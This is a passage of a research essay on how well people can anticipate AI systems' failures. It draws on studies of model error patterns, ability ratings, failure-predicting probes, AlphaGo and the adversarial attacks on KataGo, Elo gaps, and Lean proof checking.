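GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered a lot. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. But the evidence for that ranking is weak, because the scores in the last column differ by about 0.01 and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions.

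Vafa and colleagues also scale the scores so that, when mistakes are heavily penalized, a model gets almost no credit for making fewer of them. The last column is then close to people's average doubt that a model would correctly answer the questions it got wrong. On that reading, people gave GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of correctly answering the questions it failed, and gave Alpaca, a far weaker model, about 61%. GPT-4 failed less often, but its failures were about as surprising as Alpaca's. The more secure finding is that a large gain in ability did not make the remaining failures easier to foresee.

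Overconfidence could still cancel some of the benefit of a better system. Qi and Wang show this in a mathematical model where a worker divides limited effort among several projects. If the worker thinks the AI is better than it is, they put too little effort into each project, and over some range a larger AI system then makes the joint results worse. Underestimating the AI only slows the gains. This theoretical result shows that such a reversal is possible, but not how often it happens.

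### Are tasks that people find easy safe?

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested the natural assumption that a machine that can do hard things can also do easy ones. They gave 32 models, up to GPT-4, tasks involving addition, anagrams, geography, science questions, and rearranging information such as a conference schedule. They rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on the percentage of people expected to fail it.

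Nearly every model made more mistakes on questions that are harder for people, so human difficulty was a useful guide to errors. But models still made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty, including the lowest. None of the LLaMA models, for instance, reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. The only safe region was easy science questions, which GPT-4 answered almost perfectly.

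Early models often avoided questions they couldn't answer. Later models much more often gave plausible wrong answers, and people checking the answers to difficult questions often missed the errors. As a result, users get the worst feedback on difficult questions, where they need it most.

Lists of such failures go out of date quickly. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* re-examined a reading task on which people had seemed to outperform language models. The newer models o1-mini and GPT-5 made no mistakes on it. An older model, Llama-2-70b, was also perfect when scored by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the right and wrong answers. When people couldn't reread the text, they did worse than a range of models. So some of the apparent gap came from how researchers ran the test.

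As a model improves, how hard a problem is for people can also become a weaker guide to how hard it is for the model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, on about 4,000 school competition problems in mathematics, with difficulty ratings based on how students had done. The model was run at three settings, each making it reason for longer before answering. The correlation between the problems' difficulty for students and their estimated difficulty for the model fell from about 0.65 at the lowest setting to about 0.45 at the highest. Some of this drop may occur because a model that solves more problems leaves fewer failures to predict.

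### How people react to surprising errors

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested the expectation that users lose faith in a system that fails at something easy. After registering their predictions, they had 577 American adults watch an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams. The tool failed at one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

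| Errors seen in ten tries | Average bid |
|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.21 |

People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid $0.23 on average, and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid $0.25. The difference was not statistically significant, though errors on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI slightly more.

The bids also suggest that people adjusted too little to the number of errors. When the tool's success rate dropped from 90% to 50%, bids fell from $0.27 to $0.21. For someone who cares only about average winnings, that is equivalent to lowering the estimated chance of success by only 12 points, from 54% to 42%. The levels of the bids are harder to interpret than this change, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their own skill or disliked the risk.

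Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind a strange pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. For example, calculators are superhuman at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation, and people know what to use them for. The errors in the experiment followed a simple rule, which is easier to learn than the errors of a chatbot that fails at one phrasing of a sum but not another.

### Measuring distance from the familiar

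Engineers can estimate where their equations for a gas will fail by calculating how quickly the gas changes from place to place. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar measure for images. It gauges how far a distorted image is from a familiar one by how much harder people find it to recognise.

They used existing results for people who had sorted images into 16 categories. The images were clear or had one of 65 combinations of type and strength of distortion, such as blurring, added noise or low contrast. The team turned each accuracy p into ln(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0% and 100%, and then calculated

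Δ = (average for distorted images − average for clear images) / (spread for clear images)

Suppose people recognise 95% of clear images and the spread is 0.5. If they recognise 80% of a set of distorted images, Δ is about −3.1, and if they recognise 50%, it is about −5.9. Like the ratios in physics, Δ has no units, so researchers can use it to compare blurring with noise, which are measured in different units.

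The results fell into four groups, which the team calls reference, near, far and extreme. In the extreme group, people were only guessing. The pattern of people's mistakes depended more on how difficult the images were than on the type of distortion, which supports using a single scale.

Even where models were as accurate as people, they tended to fail on different images. People's mistakes matched each other's better than any model's mistakes matched theirs. Of two common kinds of image model, one made more human-like errors in the near group and the other did in the far group. Δ is therefore useful for predicting when other people will start to struggle, but it is a much weaker guide to which images a model will get wrong. Researchers can calculate it only for tasks that people have already tried and that have known answers.

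### Do missing human abilities explain the misjudgments?

When someone does something impressive, we reasonably assume they also have the ordinary abilities that usually go with it. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that our expectations of AI are so often wrong because we make the same assumption about it. Developers train AI systems mostly on the products of human thought, such as text and images. These contain little trace of some of the processes behind them, including checking one's own work and changing course when a method fails.

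Mineault and colleagues' main example is a request for a web app for practising three chess endgames. The strongest models of late 2025 wrote hundreds of lines of good code but most often filled the app with impossible positions. The code loaded a chess library that could have detected the mistake. They say a novice programmer might struggle to make the pieces draggable but would at least check that the app worked. They accept that newer models may get this example right.

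They also compare how success falls as tasks get longer, by dividing the task length each model completes 80% of the time by the length it completes half the time. If every minute of a task carries the same risk of a fatal mistake, this ratio is 0.32. They find about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos, and cite 0.04 for people. If both follow the same type of curve, then on tasks ten times as long as those they complete half the time, people would succeed about 21% of the time and the models about 3%. A manager who expects an AI system's success to fall with task length as a person's does would overestimate it on long tasks.

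The figures don't fit the argument neatly. METR's horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 give a ratio of about 0.1, between the two. A ratio of 0.04 means people fail one in five tasks that are only a twenty-fifth as long as the tasks they fail half the time, so this ratio isn't simply a sign of reliability.

Mineault and colleagues did not measure anyone's expectations, and they offer no test of whether a missing ability causes a given failure. But their account fits the survey by Vafa and colleagues, in which people assumed that a model's abilities come in familiar combinations. For now, the account is more a plausible explanation of the errors than a way to predict them.

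### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

A more practical approach is to ask what a task requires instead of how hard it is overall. Lexin Zhou, who led the 2024 study of easy tasks, also led the work on ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a set of ratings for this purpose. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rate each question on 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves.

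The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample. The team then gave the questions to 15 models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, so a model with an ability of 4 in logical reasoning gets about half of the level-4 questions right.

One small reasoning model had ability levels of 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. A typical question in a set of school mathematics problems demands levels 2, 1 and 0, and the model got 90.5% of the set right. It got 13.3% on a set of olympiad problems that demand levels of around 4 and sometimes 5. It got 59.1% on a science test, slightly less than on some olympiad problems that demand more reasoning, because the science test also requires specialist knowledge. People who call all of these "reasoning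 tests" could easily disagree about whether the model can reason.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) trained a simple program to predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly. It used the ratings, plus an extra rating for how easily the question can be guessed. In their preprint, they report an average AUROC of 0.84 for familiar kinds of question, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new collections of questions. The drop for new collections came mainly from reasoning models. Predicting from a model's average score alone would give 0.5, because that score doesn't distinguish between questions.

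This is probably the best existing map of where language models fail, but it is too coarse for a user who can tolerate very little error. On new collections, the predicted chances of success were off by about 4 percentage points on average, so a predicted 99% could well be 95% in practice. The set also has few extremely difficult questions, and the best of the 15 models, such as OpenAI's o1, still often succeeded at level 5. Finding the limits of today's strongest models this way would require harder questions.

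The ratings also cover only what a system can do. People who worry about disasters care at least as much about its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses ADeLe in work on measuring propensities.

### Do the systems give any warning of their own?

A model might contain information that its users lack about whether it will answer a question successfully. Just before each model started to answer, Lugoloobi and colleagues recorded its activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a question. For each model, they trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts success from those numbers.

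The probes worked fairly well, but less well as the model improved. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-OSS-20B got 86.6% of mathematics problems right and the probe had an AUROC of 0.78. At the highest setting, the figures were 92.0% and 0.64. If the probe's scores follow bell curves, a user who checks the 20% of problems it ranks as riskiest would catch about half of the failures in the first case and about a third in the second. A more complicated probe brought the AUROC at the highest setting back to 0.76, which means that much of the information was still there.

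Models' own ratings of a problem's difficulty seem to predict their errors less well. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate economics problems and separately asked each model to rate the problems' difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving them. The correlation between a model's rating and its accuracy was only −0.185. Each problem also had a version with a red herring, a passage irrelevant to the answer.

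| Model's own rating of the problem | Correct, clean version | Correct, with red herring |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 67% | 49% |
| Second quarter | 68% | 53% |
| Third quarter | 59% | 49% |
| Hardest quarter | 38% | 32% |

The models could pick out the hardest problems, but their difficulty ratings for the rest did little to predict whether they would solve them. Red herrings hurt performance most on problems that the models had rated easy, partly because the models often failed the hardest problems even without red herrings. The pattern became much less clear when Akimitsu left out problems that a model rarely solved.

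The models showed no sign of detecting the red herrings. They rated problems with a red herring as slightly easier on average, although that difference could be chance. When asked to explain their answers, they did so about as often with a red herring as without one. The answer followed from the reasoning shown in 85% of responses with a red herring and 86% without, so a reader who checks only for that would usually miss these errors. Models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as models that don't.

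The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained each probe on hundreds or thousands of problems whose results they already knew, whereas Akimitsu simply asked. The wording of the question may matter too. With the probes, it was easier to predict from the activations how hard people would find a problem than how likely the model was to solve it. A model asked about "difficulty" may therefore be reporting difficulty for people, though neither study tested this. Lugoloobi and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which models could predict whether they were correct when asked that directly.

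A probe is also specific to one model and, so far, to one kind of problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on code. Anyone who wants this warning must first collect correct answers for their kind of task.

### Which errors are regular enough to map?

People's expectations of AI systems may be easier to map than the systems' actual behavior. Participants in the survey by Vafa and colleagues judged unnamed models, so the pattern in their guesses isn't specific to any one system. That pattern could persist through several generations of models, though it will shift as people get used to AI.

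Researchers have to measure each system's failures separately. For short questions with known answers, they can predict failures well enough to decide which answers to check first. A few weaknesses are common to many systems, so researchers don't have to rediscover them each time. Irrelevant details made 37 of the 38 models Akimitsu tested less accurate, and the exception barely changed. Anyone using a model from that period could have expected irrelevant details in a request to reduce accuracy somewhat, but couldn't have known which answer would be affected.

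Researchers have much less evidence about long, open-ended work. The same request can succeed on one run and fail on the next, and people may disagree about what counts as success. Systems that don't exist yet have no results to learn from. All of these maps also depend on somebody knowing the right answers, which becomes harder when a system is better at a task than the people judging it.

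## Could the ability gap between judge and system serve as the ratio?

People's intuitive judgments about an AI system may get steadily worse as its skill rises above their own. The **ability gap** is the difference in skill between the judge and the system on a given kind of task. If this gap worked as v/c does in mechanics, people could measure it, look up the likely error in their judgments, and stop trusting those judgments once the error exceeded their tolerance.

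Chess is a good place to try this because its players already have numerical ratings. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the system that most of them use. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's average score per game should be

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

| Rating gap D | Expected score of the stronger player |
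|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

At a rating gap of 400, Elo's formula gives the stronger player an expected score of 1/1.1, or 0.91, which is ten points for every one the weaker player scores. At a gap of 800, the ratio is a hundred to one. Chess therefore has a dimensionless parameter, 10^(D/400), where D is the rating gap, and it alone determines the expected score in Elo's formula.

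### A rating gap is about who wins

Someone who knows nothing about chess except two players' ratings can predict which of them will win, and a larger gap makes the prediction safer. Judging a single move is a different skill, and the same gap can leave one loser much better able than another to understand what went wrong. A beginner who keeps leaving pieces where the opponent can take them might lose to a club player rated 400 points higher, but will see each mistake immediately when the club player points it out. A grandmaster who loses to a program rated 400 points higher might study the decisive move for an hour and still not see why it was better than the alternatives.

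Lewis makes a related point about using Elo ratings to measure AI ability. If your chance of beating me on a maths test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, you have made two equal steps on an Elo scale, but you haven't necessarily gained the same amount of mathematical ability each time.

To test the proposal directly, researchers could show a program's move and a worse one to players of many ratings, and record how often they picked the better move. If their accuracy depended only on the gap between their rating and the program's, that gap would be the right ratio. The existing evidence from games is less systematic.

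### What experts made of move 37

In March 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first took AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes a Wired report in which Fan Hui, the European champion, called the move "not a human move". Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000.

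A score of 4–1 corresponds to a gap of about 240 rating points, although five games are far too few to measure it well. The commentators were probably weaker than Lee, so the gap between them and the system was larger. Still, it seems that experts misjudged the move even though the system was not vastly stronger than they were.

Some of AlphaGo's other moves were confusing for a reason that had little to do with skill. AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by twenty. People often use the margin to judge who is ahead, so a move that gave up points could look like a blunder. A weaker player who knew AlphaGo's objective might have judged such a move more accurately than a stronger player who didn't.

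Move 37 is also famous because it worked. In the fourth game, AlphaGo made several moves that commentators thought were mistakes, and it lost. We would have to count both kinds of case to know how reliable an expert's first reaction is.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) studied whether people can learn to see the point of such moves. The team used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that separated its preferred line of play from worse ones. They called these patterns concepts, and kept the ones that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

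Four grandmasters, all with current or former world championship titles, then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions before trying new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
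| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 25% to 47%. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, reports that they improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, and describes the result as a proof of concept. The study had no comparison group that practised on unrelated puzzles, so the grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves in general.

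In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, inviting a pawn to attack it. The bishop then retreated to the natural square, and the pawn's advance had weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice a queen in some lines. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" after seeing it. On the final puzzles, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose something else.

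So these players could often understand a good move they had failed to find, or had considered and rejected. An hour studying AlphaZero's analysis could change how well a player judged AlphaZero's moves while hardly changing the player's rating. How much a player improved also didn't correspond to their rating, although four players are too few to establish much about that.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, even though the program had never seen a human game. This may help explain why the grandmasters could make sense of its ideas.

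### A superhuman program that people can beat

Go is a harder case for the proposal. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

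The attacker otherwise plays Go badly, and human amateurs beat it. A Go expert on the team studied its games, learned the trick and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since beaten several top programs the same way.

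Elo's formula turns a score of 97.3% into a lead of about 620 points, which puts the attacker far above KataGo. But KataGo is far above professionals, professionals are above amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. No set of ratings can fit all of those results, because each player would have to be rated above itself.

These games also show people judging correctly despite a huge gap in ability. Wang and colleagues describe KataGo's errors as severe mistakes that a human would avoid, so an ordinary player could judge those positions better than KataGo did. Yet people had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. A player who thought KataGo understood Go better than any human was right about nearly every position in normal play, but couldn't tell which positions were the exceptions.

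Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether the weakness could be repaired:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to its training. The improved program never lost to the original attacker, but after some further training the attacker won 92% of games with a slightly different ring. A separate attacker found a new trick that had nothing to do with rings.
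- The team put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for new weaknesses and KataGo then trained against them. A fresh attacker still won 81% of games, using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program. It did less well when KataGo searched more moves ahead.
- They also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, and it fell for the ring attack too.

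Humans find the various rings much alike and about equally easy to defend against, but training KataGo on some of them did not reliably help it against the others. Later repairs may have worked better, but as of 2024 KataGo still had a weakness that people can explain to a novice, despite its very large lead in average skill.

### Is there one ability to measure?

The gap between a chess player and a chess program concerns a single game, but people who worry about superintelligence, or dismiss the worry, usually mean a gap in intelligence as a whole. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no such quantity exists, except perhaps in an arbitrary form.

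They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A system can do well with some of the very many possible goals and environments and badly with others. To get a single number, someone must divide these into types and decide how much each type counts. A different, equally reasonable choice could give a very different number.

The sign of the ability gap can depend on how tasks are weighted, even if the judge and the system stay the same. Suppose a judge scores 90 on one kind of task and 30 on another, while a system scores 40 and 95. If both kinds count equally, the system leads by 67.5 to 60. If the first kind makes up 70% of the total, the judge leads by 72 to 56.5.

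Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines strengths and weaknesses in ways people don't expect, and KataGo fits this description well. They argue that one absurd failure doesn't prove a system lacks general intelligence, any more than an optical illusion proves that humans lack it, and that a high IQ score doesn't prove broad ability.

They also expect people to stay ahead of AI at some things as long as the two are built differently. This seems less secure. A different design is a good reason to expect a different pattern of errors, but a system's weakest skill could still exceed the human level. If a system became better than its judge at everything, it would be ahead under any choice of weights. The choice would still affect the size of the gap, which a threshold for trusting intuition depends on.

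### The evidence for a common factor

AI models' test scores appear to vary along far fewer dimensions than this argument suggests. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number for each model. Epoch AI's earlier analysis of 39 benchmarks, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found that a single dimension accounted for the scores very well. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found strong positive correlations between scores, using 39 models and 14 benchmarks.

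Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.68 means that the model with the higher score on one test also scores higher on a test from a different category about three times in four. If the tests were unrelated, that would happen half the time.

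Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that different abilities are only weakly correlated. The correlations on these benchmarks are not weak, so a single scale is more useful for ranking AI models against each other than Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument implies.

Some of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones, since models released years apart differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI notes. Similarly, among schoolchildren of all ages, taller ones tend to read better because height and reading ability both increase with age, not because they are one ability. The number of factors also depends on which models and tests researchers include. The *ADELE technical blog*, from the project that rates tasks by the abilities they demand, cites one study that found three factors, another that found one, and an analysis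 by Epoch that found two.

A larger problem is that the ability gap compares a model with a person, and a factor that ranks models may not rank people on the same scale. Most people solve some visual puzzles almost perfectly and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many models have done well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles. No single scale can put people above those models for the puzzles and below them for the science. A higher score on the common factor is good evidence that a model will be better at many things, but it doesn't measure how far the model's ability is from that of the person judging it.

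### Checking a proof instead of judging it

The ability gap matters much less when people can check an answer without relying on their sense of whether it is right. For example, it takes some work to find two numbers that multiply to give 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 are correct by multiplying them. They don't need to know how someone found the answer or how clever that person was.

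Mathematicians can now do something similar for long proofs, using a program called Lean. They write the theorem and its proof as code, and Lean checks whether every step follows from the rules of logic and the axioms of mathematics, however reasonable the step looks. For example, to prove that the square of an odd number is odd, they write the number as 2k + 1 and its square as 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. Lean confirms that the algebra is right and that the result has the form of an odd number.

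Computer checking of proofs was useful well before AI wrote many of them. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, since no researcher can personally verify every result. Even the person who wrote a proof may be unsure of it. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, recalls that Thomas Hales turned to computer checking to convince others of his proof about the densest way to stack balls, and that Peter Scholze did so to convince himself that one of his own proofs was correct.

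On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean. Because Lean checks these proofs, readers don't have to judge whether they seem plausible or know enough mathematics to follow them. Lean could not have found the proofs itself, so by any ordinary measure the ability gap between Lean and the model was enormous, but this didn't stop Lean from checking the model's work.

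The results without Lean proofs still depend on expert readers. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of them may contain errors. Within four days, Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

Lean proves exactly what the code states, so someone must confirm that the code states the original problem. For example, if a user declares 3 and 5 as natural numbers, Lean calculates 3 − 5 as 0, because natural numbers can't be negative. A formula with a minus sign may then mean something its author didn't intend. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet compared the formal statements in OpenAI's release with the original problems. That comparison takes judgment, but reading a statement is usually far easier than following a proof that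 may run to many pages.

Lean can't show that a theorem is important either. Leech and colleagues report that the release covers 90 of the 500 leading open problems in mathematics, but AI systems produced that ranking.

### Which questions have no such check?

Other answers from AI systems can be checked to varying degrees:

| Question | Possible check | What people must still judge |
|---|---|---|
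| Is this proof correct? | Lean | Whether the code states the right problem |
| Does this program work? | Tests, or a proof that it meets a written specification | Whether the tests or specification cover what users need |
| Is this chess move good? | Playing on from the position, or asking a stronger program | Whether the opponent's replies were good enough to test it |
| Was this medical advice good? | Comparing the health of patients who did and didn't follow it | Whether the two groups were otherwise alike |
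| Is this a good plan for a country's economy? | Results years later | What would have happened under another plan |
| Would a far more capable system be safe? | None before such a system exists | Almost everything |

For the questions near the bottom, people can't define a right answer precisely enough for a computer to test it, or they can't get the answer in time. Lean could not check the claim "This system will not harm anyone" until someone defined harm, described the system's behaviour mathematically and specified what the system might encounter in the world. Any proof would apply to the real system only to the extent that this description was accurate.

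Someone could still use Lean to write out the argument that advanced AI will cause a disaster, with each premise as an assumption. Lean could then confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but a Moorean critic can already grant that. The critic claims that one of the premises must be false, and Lean doesn't test this because it accepts whatever assumptions its user enters.

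## Does the lack of a successor theory leave the boundary unknown?

People have to judge for themselves how plausible the premises of an argument about advanced AI are. To rely on those judgments, they need some idea of where such judgments stop being accurate. According to one argument, nobody can have that yet:

1. Physicists learn where a theory fails from its successor theory.
2. AI has no mature theory that could do the same for intuitive judgments.
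3. Nobody can therefore say where those judgments fail.

Much of the history of physics supports the first premise. *Small-r realism* (2026), a draft chapter on the philosophy of science, describes a hypothetical nineteenth-century physicist who cautiously calls Newton's theory "approximately true", suspecting that something in it is wrong but unable to say what. The chapter illustrates the difficulty with the Washington Monument. "The monument is approximately 560 feet tall" is clear, and correct to within six feet. "It is approximately true that the monument, a granite column in the Mall, is 560 feet tall" is unclear, because the error could be in the height, material, shape or location. Similarly, a Newtonian could not have known that "approximately" applied to speeds near that of light. Someone who calls their sense of AI "roughly right" has the same problem.

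The physicist Charles Misner gives successor theories an even larger role. In *Should scientists think harder about explaining the concept "theory"?* (Physics Today, 2015), he proposes the name "certified theories" for theories that better ones have shown to be reliable within known limits. He says experiments have already falsified these theories, so nobody needs to worry that a future experiment will. His main example is Newtonian mechanics.

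Rohrlich and Hardin (1983), in *Established Theories*, defend a similar view. They call a theory established if it is mature and has known limits, and they argue that these limits protect it from being falsified by a later theory. Their definition requires people to know the limits, but it leaves open whether people can find those limits before a successor theory exists.

### Finding a limit before the successor arrives

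The first premise is too strong, because physicists could show that Fermi's theory had to fail before they had a better one. Rivat (2025), in *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer*, applies the same method to much older laws. According to Galileo, falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate g. Rivat adds every correction that could depend on the height z:

acceleration = g × [1 + a₁(z/z₀) + a₂(z/z₀)² + …]

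Here z₀ is the unknown height at which the law breaks down, and a₁ and a₂ are unknown pure numbers. Suppose measurements show that gravity weakens by 0.031% per kilometre. If a₁ is about one in size, z₀ is about 3,200 kilometres. Newton's theory later shows that z₀ is the earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres, and that a₁ is −2, so the estimate is right to within a factor of two. The measurements also show, without Newton's theory, that Galileo's law is accurate to 1% up to about 32 kilometres.

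Newton's law of gravity allows similar corrections in powers of r₀/r, where r is the distance from the attracting body. A first correction with a coefficient of one would account for the unexplained turning of Mercury's orbit if r₀ were about 9 kilometres for the Sun. General relativity gives about 3 kilometres. So nineteenth-century astronomers could in principle have estimated how small and dense an object must be for Newton's law to fail badly near it. But they would have had to treat the law as the first term of a series, and they had no good reason to prefer this correction to a hidden planet or to Hall's small change in the exponent of distance.

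The method also works only for the quantity that someone has thought to vary. For example, a series in height doesn't show that Galileo's law fails at very high speeds. Where a physicist can't write down a useful series, Rivat recommends relying on a theory only in the range where tests have shown it to be accurate.

Baron, Le Bihan and Read, in *Scientific Theory and Possibility*, use this idea to answer the worry that we can know a theory's domain only in retrospect. They define the domain as the circumstances in which the theory agrees with observation. People could have listed those circumstances for Newtonian gravity without knowing about relativity. Before trusting such a list, they want the theory to have had great success in the domain, many attempts to find exceptions there to have failed, and no well-supported principle from earlier theories to imply exceptions.

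This is a reasonable answer, but it identifies where a theory works, not where it stops working, and the two can be far apart, as they may be for the Standard Model. It also requires being able to tell when circumstances are the same. Baron and colleagues describe the domain of Newtonian gravity as low speeds and weak gravity. Nobody has an equally short description of the requests a chatbot handles reliably. For some language models, "3913 + 92 =" and "Add 3913 and 92" turned out to be different circumstances.

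### Alternatives nobody has thought of

Scientists often choose a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the right theory is among those they have considered. The physicists who puzzled over specific heats, for example, blamed several assumptions before anyone proposed that vibrations take up energy in steps. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives, some of which later replaced the theories they accepted. According to *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, he concludes that today's best fundamental theories very likely have alternatives that nobody has thought of and that fit the present evidence at least as well.

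Rivat's estimates are partly protected from this problem because the correction terms can represent many kinds of new physics, including kinds nobody has imagined. But the new physics must respect most of the old law's principles, and Ruetsche's worry about the Standard Model suggests that the real successor may not do so.

Arguments about AI often work by elimination too. One person finds an obstacle to each way they have considered that an AI system could cause a disaster, and concludes that disaster is very unlikely. Another finds a flaw in each way they have considered of controlling the system, and concludes that disaster is likely. Both may have missed the possibility that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* reports that in 1823 the chemists Prevost and Dumas wrote that their failures to isolate the colouring matter of blood made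 it almost certain that nobody ever would. Forty years later, others had isolated it.

It is harder to say how often people miss the right possibility. Stanford accepts that in everyday life they can usually think of the serious ones. For example, if the car keys aren't in the coat or on the table, they are probably in one of a few other places. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* objects that it is unclear where his problem of unconceived alternatives applies.

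Counting overturned theories doesn't resolve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which Mizrahi randomly picked 40 theories from 124 he had collected. Scientists had abandoned 15% of the 40, still debated 12% and accepted the rest. This suggests that lists of famous failures exaggerate how often theories fail. But the 15% includes only theories abandoned so far, and scientists may later abandon some that they accept today.

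Stanford's problem is therefore a reason to be less sure of any argument by elimination, but it doesn't establish how much less. It seems more serious for AI systems far beyond present ones than for chemistry, where people have had many chances to discover possibilities they had left out.

### An intuition has no next term

The judgment "that's absurd" contains no formula to add a correction to. Rivat's method therefore can't start, even if the person making the judgment admits that it is only approximate.

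People could instead give their judgments as probabilities, compare them with what happens, and see whether the errors grow with some quantity. This would be closer to measuring gravity at several heights. But a physicist can choose which correction to look for before measuring it, because the law's principles limit the possible terms. Nothing similar limits the ways a person's judgment of a chatbot can go wrong. People therefore have to guess which quantity to use, and the gap in playing strength, which seemed a natural choice, did badly in Go.

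Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting experts need no formula, but they don't give the size of the error either.

An intuition can also combine a well-tested expectation with an untested explanation. Rivat gives an example from eighteenth-century chemistry. Chemists knew that burning a substance, or heating a metal in air, involved some kind of exchange. Many thought the material gave off a substance called phlogiston. Metals usually gained weight when heated, so chemists commonly assumed that phlogiston was lighter than air, though nobody could test this independently. The metals were actually taking up oxygen. The chemists' evidence justified their belief that an exchange took place, but didn't show its direction.

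A person who has seen a chatbot answer fifty questions about leases correctly is in a similar position. They have good evidence that it will answer the next ordinary lease question correctly, but much weaker evidence that it understands law as a lawyer does, or that it will notice when a client has left out an important fact.

### The equations of a network are known

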